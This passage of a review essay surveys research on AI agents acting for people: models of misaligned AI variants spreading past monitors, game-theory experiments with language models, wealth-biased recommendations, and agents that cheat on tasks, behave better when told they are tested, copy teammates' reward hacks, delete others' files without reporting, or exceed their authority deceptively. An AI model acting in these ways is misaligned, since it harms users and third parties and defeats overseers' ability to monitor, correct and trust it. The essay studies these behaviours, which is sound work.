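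The same can happen when the agents' interests almost coincide. In a standard version of the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. The players' payoffs have a correlation of about 0.99 because both depend mostly on the lower claim. Yet if one player claims 100, the other gets 101 by claiming 99, which gives the first a reason to claim 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, where both claim 2. Sourbut and colleagues show that as the number of possible claims grows, alignment between the agents approaches 1 while the loss to their principals approaches its maximum.

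Their main theorem limits how much the principals can lose on average, compared with the best they could achieve together. If all the principals' utilities vary by similar amounts and the agents' are on the same scale as theirs, it simplifies to

loss ≤ M(1 − a) + (w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − c)(w* − w₀).

Here a is the agents' average alignment with their principals, c is their collective capability, and M is a constant that depends on the size of the utilities. The other symbols are average payoffs to the agents: w* in their best outcome, w₀ in their worst equilibrium, and wₑ in the worst outcome that could result from mistakes of the size each agent is prone to. The three terms cover misalignment, individual mistakes and failure to cooperate. In the extreme dilemma, a is 1, the agents make no mistakes and c is 0, so the limit is 99 − 1 = 98, which is exactly what each person loses. If the agents could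 achieve half the possible improvement, the limit would be 49.

Sourbut and colleagues prove a second bound, on the gap between the group's best outcome and what everyone would have if each got their favourite outcome. This gap is at most a constant multiplied by 1 minus the collective alignment.

The general theorem adds a fourth source of loss, which arises when the agents' utilities are on different scales. Suppose one outcome is worth 5 to Ann and nothing to Bob, and another is worth 3 to each. The second has the higher total, 6 rather than 5. But if Ann's agent represents her preferences with numbers twice as large, the totals become 10 and 9, and agents that maximise the sum of their utilities will choose the first. Bob then gets nothing, even though both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and cooperate perfectly. Agents like these always reach an outcome on the Pareto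 frontier, but which one depends on how much weight each person receives. The agents' scales affect those weights, so the disagreement over fair standards also applies to the choice of scales.

The researchers also varied one measure at a time in randomly generated games, and the principals did better as each measure rose. In small games, where coordination was easy, alignment mattered more than capability. Alignment was also much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations, because an agent's behaviour alone doesn't reveal what it could have achieved.

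The model assumes that each person has exactly one agent and takes no action of their own. It also counts only the welfare of people who have agents. Two companies' agents that learned to keep prices high together would score well on cooperation, even though customers without an agent would pay more. Cooperation between AIs is therefore desirable when they represent everyone affected, but dangerous when people rely on the AIs to compete with or monitor each other.

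### Which AIs spread

Differences among AIs also matter because some kinds may become more common than others. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave humans a share of their resources, x, and misaligned variants leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability q and take away a fraction σ of its resources. An aligned variant therefore keeps 1 − x and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average, so misaligned variants spread if

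σq < x.

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 0.25, monitors catch half of the misaligned ones, and the penalty is 0.4. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, less than the 0.25 that aligned variants give up. Misaligned variants therefore keep 0.80 on average, compared with 0.75 for aligned ones, and they spread. If each variant reproduces in proportion to what it keeps, misaligned variants that start as 1 per cent of the population become the majority after 72 generations. Monitors would have to catch more than 62.5 per cent of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading at this penalty.

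The more the aligned variants leave for humans, the harder they are to protect. If they left only 0.05, the same expected penalty of 0.20 would easily be enough. Economic growth that let people live well on a smaller share of resources would therefore also help aligned AIs compete.

The outcome can depend on the starting point if the monitors come from the population they monitor, because misaligned monitors may not report others like themselves. Mohseni assumes that the chance of detection falls in proportion to the share of misaligned variants, z, from q₀ when there are none. If σq₀ is greater than x, there is a tipping point at

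z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

With the penalty raised to 0.8 and q₀ at 0.5, the tipping point is 1 − 0.25/0.40 = 0.375:

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.36 | Decline |
| 37.5% | 0.31 | 0.25 | Hold steady |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 | Spread |

Misaligned variants die out below the tipping point and take over above it. A population that has long been safe could therefore become unsafe after a single shock, such as the release of a popular model with a hidden flaw. With the original penalty of 0.4, there is no tipping point, and misaligned variants spread no matter how rare they are at first. For this reason, Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population.

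One objection is that AI models don't multiply freely, because developers decide which ones to copy, modify or retire, and customers decide which ones to pay for. Mohseni accepts this and, citing Boudry and Friederich, compares the process to domestication rather than natural selection. In the model, a developer penalizes a misaligned variant by retiring it. If retirement removes all the variant's resources, σ is 1, and developers need to catch only a little over a quarter of misaligned variants when x is 0.25.

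This reply keeps the formula but makes the conclusion much less alarming as long as developers are in control and want to remove such variants. They may not want to if a model's misalignment harms outsiders but makes money for the company. Misalignment may also become harder to detect as AIs get better at hiding it. Mohseni assumes, rather than shows, that variants which keep more resources will grow faster. This assumption would be more plausible if AIs came to own property and pay for their own computing.

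Even if every AI cares about humans to some degree, humans can end up with a shrinking share of what the AIs produce. An AI that cares about human welfare benefits when another AI provides for humans, so each would rather leave the giving to others. Mohseni proves that in equilibrium an AI gives only if every AI that cares more has already given everything it has. The AIs that care most therefore grow most slowly. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and one gives humans 60 per cent of its output while the other gives nothing. Humans at first receive 30 per cent of the total. By the time the second AI has grown tenfold, the first produces only about a fifth of the total, and the human share has fallen to 12 per cent.

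In Mohseni's model, even one AI with resources and too little concern for humans eventually brings humans down to their pre-AI baseline or below. A well-aligned AI therefore cannot protect people indefinitely just by being generous. Either it or humans would also have to restrain the other AIs.

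## How AI systems behave in games and when acting for people

Mohseni chooses how much each AI in the model cares about humans. For real AI systems, researchers have to infer how much the systems care about other parties from their behavior. Most of the evidence comes from language models playing simple games for points. The rest comes from models that recommend purchases or carry out tasks for a user, which is closer to giving an AI discretion in practice.

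### The chance of another round

With the standard payoffs, two selfish players can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether language models respond to this chance. They began each main tournament with 24 players: two copies of a Google model, two of an OpenAI model, and two of each of ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They gave the models the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after each round, and told them to maximise their score. After each of five phases, players that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored poorly lost them.

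| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperates | GPT-4o mini cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

When the chance of another round is 25 per cent, cooperating with a grim-trigger partner gives an expected score of 4 and always defecting gives 5.33, so a selfish player should defect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out after the second phase. Its 96 per cent cooperation rate comes from just those two phases, while Gemini's 2 per cent rate includes many later matches against its own copies. An older pair of models differed in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 90 per cent and 47 per cent of the time when it was 75 per cent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate hardly changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament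 only once.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 70, 80 and 90 per cent chances of another round and found that they made no difference to how often models cooperated with a regular partner. The threshold in this game is also 50 per cent, so cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three cases. But even above the threshold, a higher chance gives a player who is unsure of its partner more reason to cooperate. If the partner might either follow grim trigger or always defect, the player must be at least 43 per cent sure of grim trigger for cooperation to be the better choice when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, but only 11 per cent sure when it is 90 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate far more when they need less confidence, unlike the models in *CoopEval*.

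Removing repetition entirely had a large effect. In dilemmas played once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Recent models therefore behave differently in single and repeated games, but the evidence that they respond to smaller changes in the chance of another round is mixed.

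### A known last round

If the players know which round is the last, theory predicts that they will defect from the start. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas in which the prompt stated that there would be ten rounds. Three models show how widely they differed:

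| | Cooperates in round 1 | Cooperates in round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | under 3% | under 3% | 2% | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano did what the theory predicts. Gemini 3 Pro mostly cooperated until the last round, when it always defected. Affonso compares this to an equilibrium that the economist David Kreps and colleagues described, in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and then exploits its partner's trust in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than half the time even in the last round, when people cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that the model treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that the model may just not do the backward reasoning from the last round that leads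 to defection.

Affonso reports that overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but these two models faced different opponents. The most advanced models played each fixed strategy once, while the cheaper ones also played each other. This affects the comparison because a model that reciprocates will cooperate less among defectors. The last two columns of the table largely avoid this problem and still show the contrast.

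Cooperation rates also changed greatly from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, so size probably explains part of OpenAI's decline. A company can't assume that the next version will deal fairly with its suppliers because the last one did.

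### Wording, memory and familiar games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection, even when they changed the labels or order of the options, or called the payoffs points, dollars or coins. But when they told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began to cooperate again in the third round.

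GPT-4 did worse at the battle of the sexes, where it failed to take turns with a partner that alternated. It improved when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Instructions about goals may matter more than labels. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points. Affonso gave the models only the rules, the history and a question, and planned to vary the stated goal but did not do this at scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash looked selfish in Tewolde and colleagues' single games and fairly cooperative in Affonso's repeated ones. Both the instruction and the repetition may have contributed to this difference.

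The amount of history available to a model can also affect how often it cooperates. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many earlier rounds seven models had access to. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time with one round, 36 per cent with five and 23 per cent with ten. With five rounds, the other six models all stayed above 93 per cent. A player can always ignore the rounds it doesn't need, so the decline looks more like a weakness of GPT-OSS-20B than a response to its incentives.

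Researchers can easily compare a model's play with the wrong theory. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated in roughly nine out of ten rounds through the fifteenth round. Nobody had told the models how long the game would last, and cooperation can be an equilibrium under that condition. The first version of the paper compared their play with the prediction for a game of known length, which is defection throughout. The revised version drops this comparison.

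Models may also have learned how to play from their training text, which contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues found that models did better in this game than in three other dilemmas, and suspect that familiarity is part of the reason. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents make memorised answers less useful, and that Gemini's change of behaviour when games were likely to end sooner looks like reasoning. That is some evidence, but textbooks also give the advice to defect when a game will probably end soon. A model that applies this advice correctly in a game might not apply it in a negotiation that nobody has labelled a dilemma.

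### Mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether outside arrangements could restore cooperation among models that play only for points. A contract can require anyone who defects against a cooperator to compensate them, as the court does in Salib and Goldstein's example. A mediator plays for anyone who delegates to it, under rules that everyone can read. It might, for example, cooperate only if both players delegate. The models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

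The researchers put scores from all four dilemmas on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common:

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Single game** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **New partner each round, with a record of past play** | 0.32 | Not calculated |
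| **Repeated game with the same partner** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contract** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation was the weakest remedy. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record yet. The average fell to 0.23 when the models could also see the records of their partners' earlier partners.

In these simulations, selection strongly favoured cooperation, whereas in Mohseni's model it favours misaligned AIs unless monitors catch and punish enough of them. Nobody in the experiment could break a contract or corrupt a mediator, so the results support Salib and Goldstein's claim that contracts can make selfish agents reliable partners, but only while someone can enforce the contracts against the stronger party.

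### Shared resources and simulated crises

Other experiments give a group of models a shared resource that they can use up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which agents share a fishing lake, a pasture, or an environment that their factories pollute. They decide each month how much to take, and they can talk between decisions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a version that lasts up to 12 months and stops early if the resource collapses.

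Suppose five fishers share a lake for 12 months. It holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave each month doubles by the next, up to 100 tons. Each can take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock. If one takes 20 in the first month, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The group can then take only 40 tons a month, or 8 each, without shrinking the stock further. The greedy fisher gains 10 tons in the first month but loses 22 over the next 11, at 2 tons a month. Even a selfish fisher should therefore hold back at first, though from the eighth month an extra 10 tons would outweigh the later losses.

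According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original GovSim study sustained the shared resource, and most failures came from an inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking too much. The original study used groups of five copies of one model, as *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes, so differences in character between the agents can't explain the collapse. In a later experiment, agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved the resource better.

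This suggests that better reasoning should make models more cooperative, but other experiments suggest the opposite. In SanctSim, agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less and avoided paying to punish others. The two findings are compatible because the incentives differ. A fisher who plans ahead leaves more fish because he will catch some of them later, whereas an agent that pays to punish a free-rider bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Better reasoning may therefore increase cooperation in the first case and reduce it in the second.

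Comparing different models can't show how reasoning affects cooperation, because the models also differ in many other ways. Affonso tested two models with and without extended reasoning and found little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 or 40 per cent of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 per cent of the time with extended reasoning and 29 per cent without. Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in single games whether or not it used extended reasoning.

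Good reasoning does not guarantee peace in a crisis either. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) finds that leading models reason in sophisticated ways when they play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. But in Fearon's account, even fully rational leaders may fight if they have reason to hide information or if power is shifting between them. A model in a simulation also has no country to lose, so its choices there are weak evidence of how much risk it would accept in a real crisis.

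### Recommendations for rich and poor users

When an AI acts for a person, the main question is whether it serves that person's aims. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) reports 325,000 tests of 13 models that recommended flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. The tests used 32 invented users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, neighbourhoods and recent troubles. Each agent received the same request, such as one from a user with a meeting in Chicago, and picked five options from the same list of 200. It could look up the user's profile or read their email.

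Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Most of the gap came from recommending more expensive options to the rich rather than cheaper ones to the poor. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended wealthy users insurance that cost $172 a month more, and poor users insurance that cost $14 a month less.

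A gap of this kind need not be a failure, since a rich traveller may well prefer a more comfortable seat. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. These are the gaps in flight prices for two of the models:

| What the agent could see, or what the user asked for | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Full profile** | $177 | $198 |
| **Two emails** | $175 | $248 |
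| **Whole inbox** | $91 | $59 |
| **User asks for the cheapest flight** | $208 | $20 |

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights that cost $336 on average to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones. With the same request, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared for Claude Opus 4.8, which had the largest gap overall. A fixed price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hiding the user's finances also reduced the gap, but hiding other details often didn't. When Claude Opus 4.8 could not see the user's employment, its gap in insurance prices grew from $284 to $317 a month.

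These agents seem to have acted on a guess about what a rich person would want, and in some cases they let the guess override what the person had said. Nothing in the experiment rewarded them for recommending more expensive options, so they differ from the adviser in Dessein's model, who has a fixed bias towards larger orders. In the delegation models, the reason to employ an agent is its knowledge of the world, but in this experiment knowledge of the principal made some agents follow their instructions less closely.

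The study used invented users and conversations of only one turn, so it measures prices rather than customer satisfaction. A real customer could have replied that the flight was too expensive.

### Bargaining and buying for people

Researchers have studied bargaining less, although companies already offer agents that shop and negotiate. When models played each other in Affonso's bargaining games, their average claims ranged from 32 to 51 per cent. As with the pie that A and B had to divide, two models that both claim 32 per cent waste 36 per cent, and two that both claim 51 per cent get nothing. A model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma did not predict how much it claimed, so a user who chooses a model for its cooperative record may still get a tough bargainer.

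The choice of model can also affect what a person buys. Affonso cites an experiment with shopping agents in which one fitness tracker accounted for 45 per cent of purchases when Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping and 6 per cent when GPT-5.1 did. The two agents can't have served the same customers equally well unless the products were nearly interchangeable.

An agent that obeys its user can harm other people. In another study that Affonso cites, AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, while people acting as agents complied with 42 per cent. In the terms of delegation games, an agent that always obeys its user is under perfect control, even if it has poor regard for everyone outside the arrangement.

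### Cheating on tasks

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by interfering with the scoring instead of doing the work. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case that harmed a third party. An agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

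Users may not notice cheating at the lowest rates. An agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of its tasks has a 45 per cent chance of finishing its first 100 without cheating. This assumes that agents cheat as often in everyday tasks as in Gray Swan's scenarios, which is probably too pessimistic, since Gray Swan chose the scenarios to reveal cheating. Monitors can also miss cheating, so the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which uses an AI monitor to find it in its own tests, treats its results as lower bounds.

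A low rate may also mean that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent. With the previous version, Claude Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. But if other models react in the same way, tests will understate misconduct by an amount that nobody can estimate from the tests alone.

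Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing.

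In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2 per cent of the others did. Mohseni's misaligned variants spread by outgrowing their rivals, which takes many generations and requires AIs to keep resources. Cheating spread among Vaid's agents without either condition. The cheats came from the same models as the honest agents and changed their conduct after seeing an example. This is also a problem for Mohseni's advice to use outside monitors, because catching a cheat does little good if other agents can still read what it wrote.

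AI agents also misbehave outside tests, but nobody knows how often. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 unverified user reports. About 79 per cent of them describe negligible or recoverable damage, and 3.4 per cent describe severe damage. Neither collection records how many tasks went well, and people are more likely to report serious failures, such as a deleted database, than minor ones, such as a slightly padded result.

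### When the other party cannot retaliate

In theory, an AI is most dangerous when it neither needs people nor fears them. No experiment has put people in that position. The last round of a game with a known end comes closest, because the partner cannot punish a defection afterward. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in that round, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually did not. But the partner was a fixed strategy that stood to lose 3 points, and the model had no use for the 2 points it could gain, so these results do not show how either model would treat people.

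*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* introduces a simulation in which one agent has a formal right to take everything left in a shared pool. Earlier simulations with language models lacked this kind of inequality. The weaker agents are also language models, and the powerful agent's position comes only from the rules of the game.

People can overrule, replace or switch off the agents that act for them. This limits the harm the agents can do but makes their good conduct harder to interpret. In Saklakov's model, an AI that expects a better chance later has reason to behave well now, whatever its aims. People who keep the formal right to decide may also already have less control than they think. A wealthy user in the flight experiment could have asked for the $91 ticket instead of the expensive one, but the agents rarely mentioned the cheaper flight.
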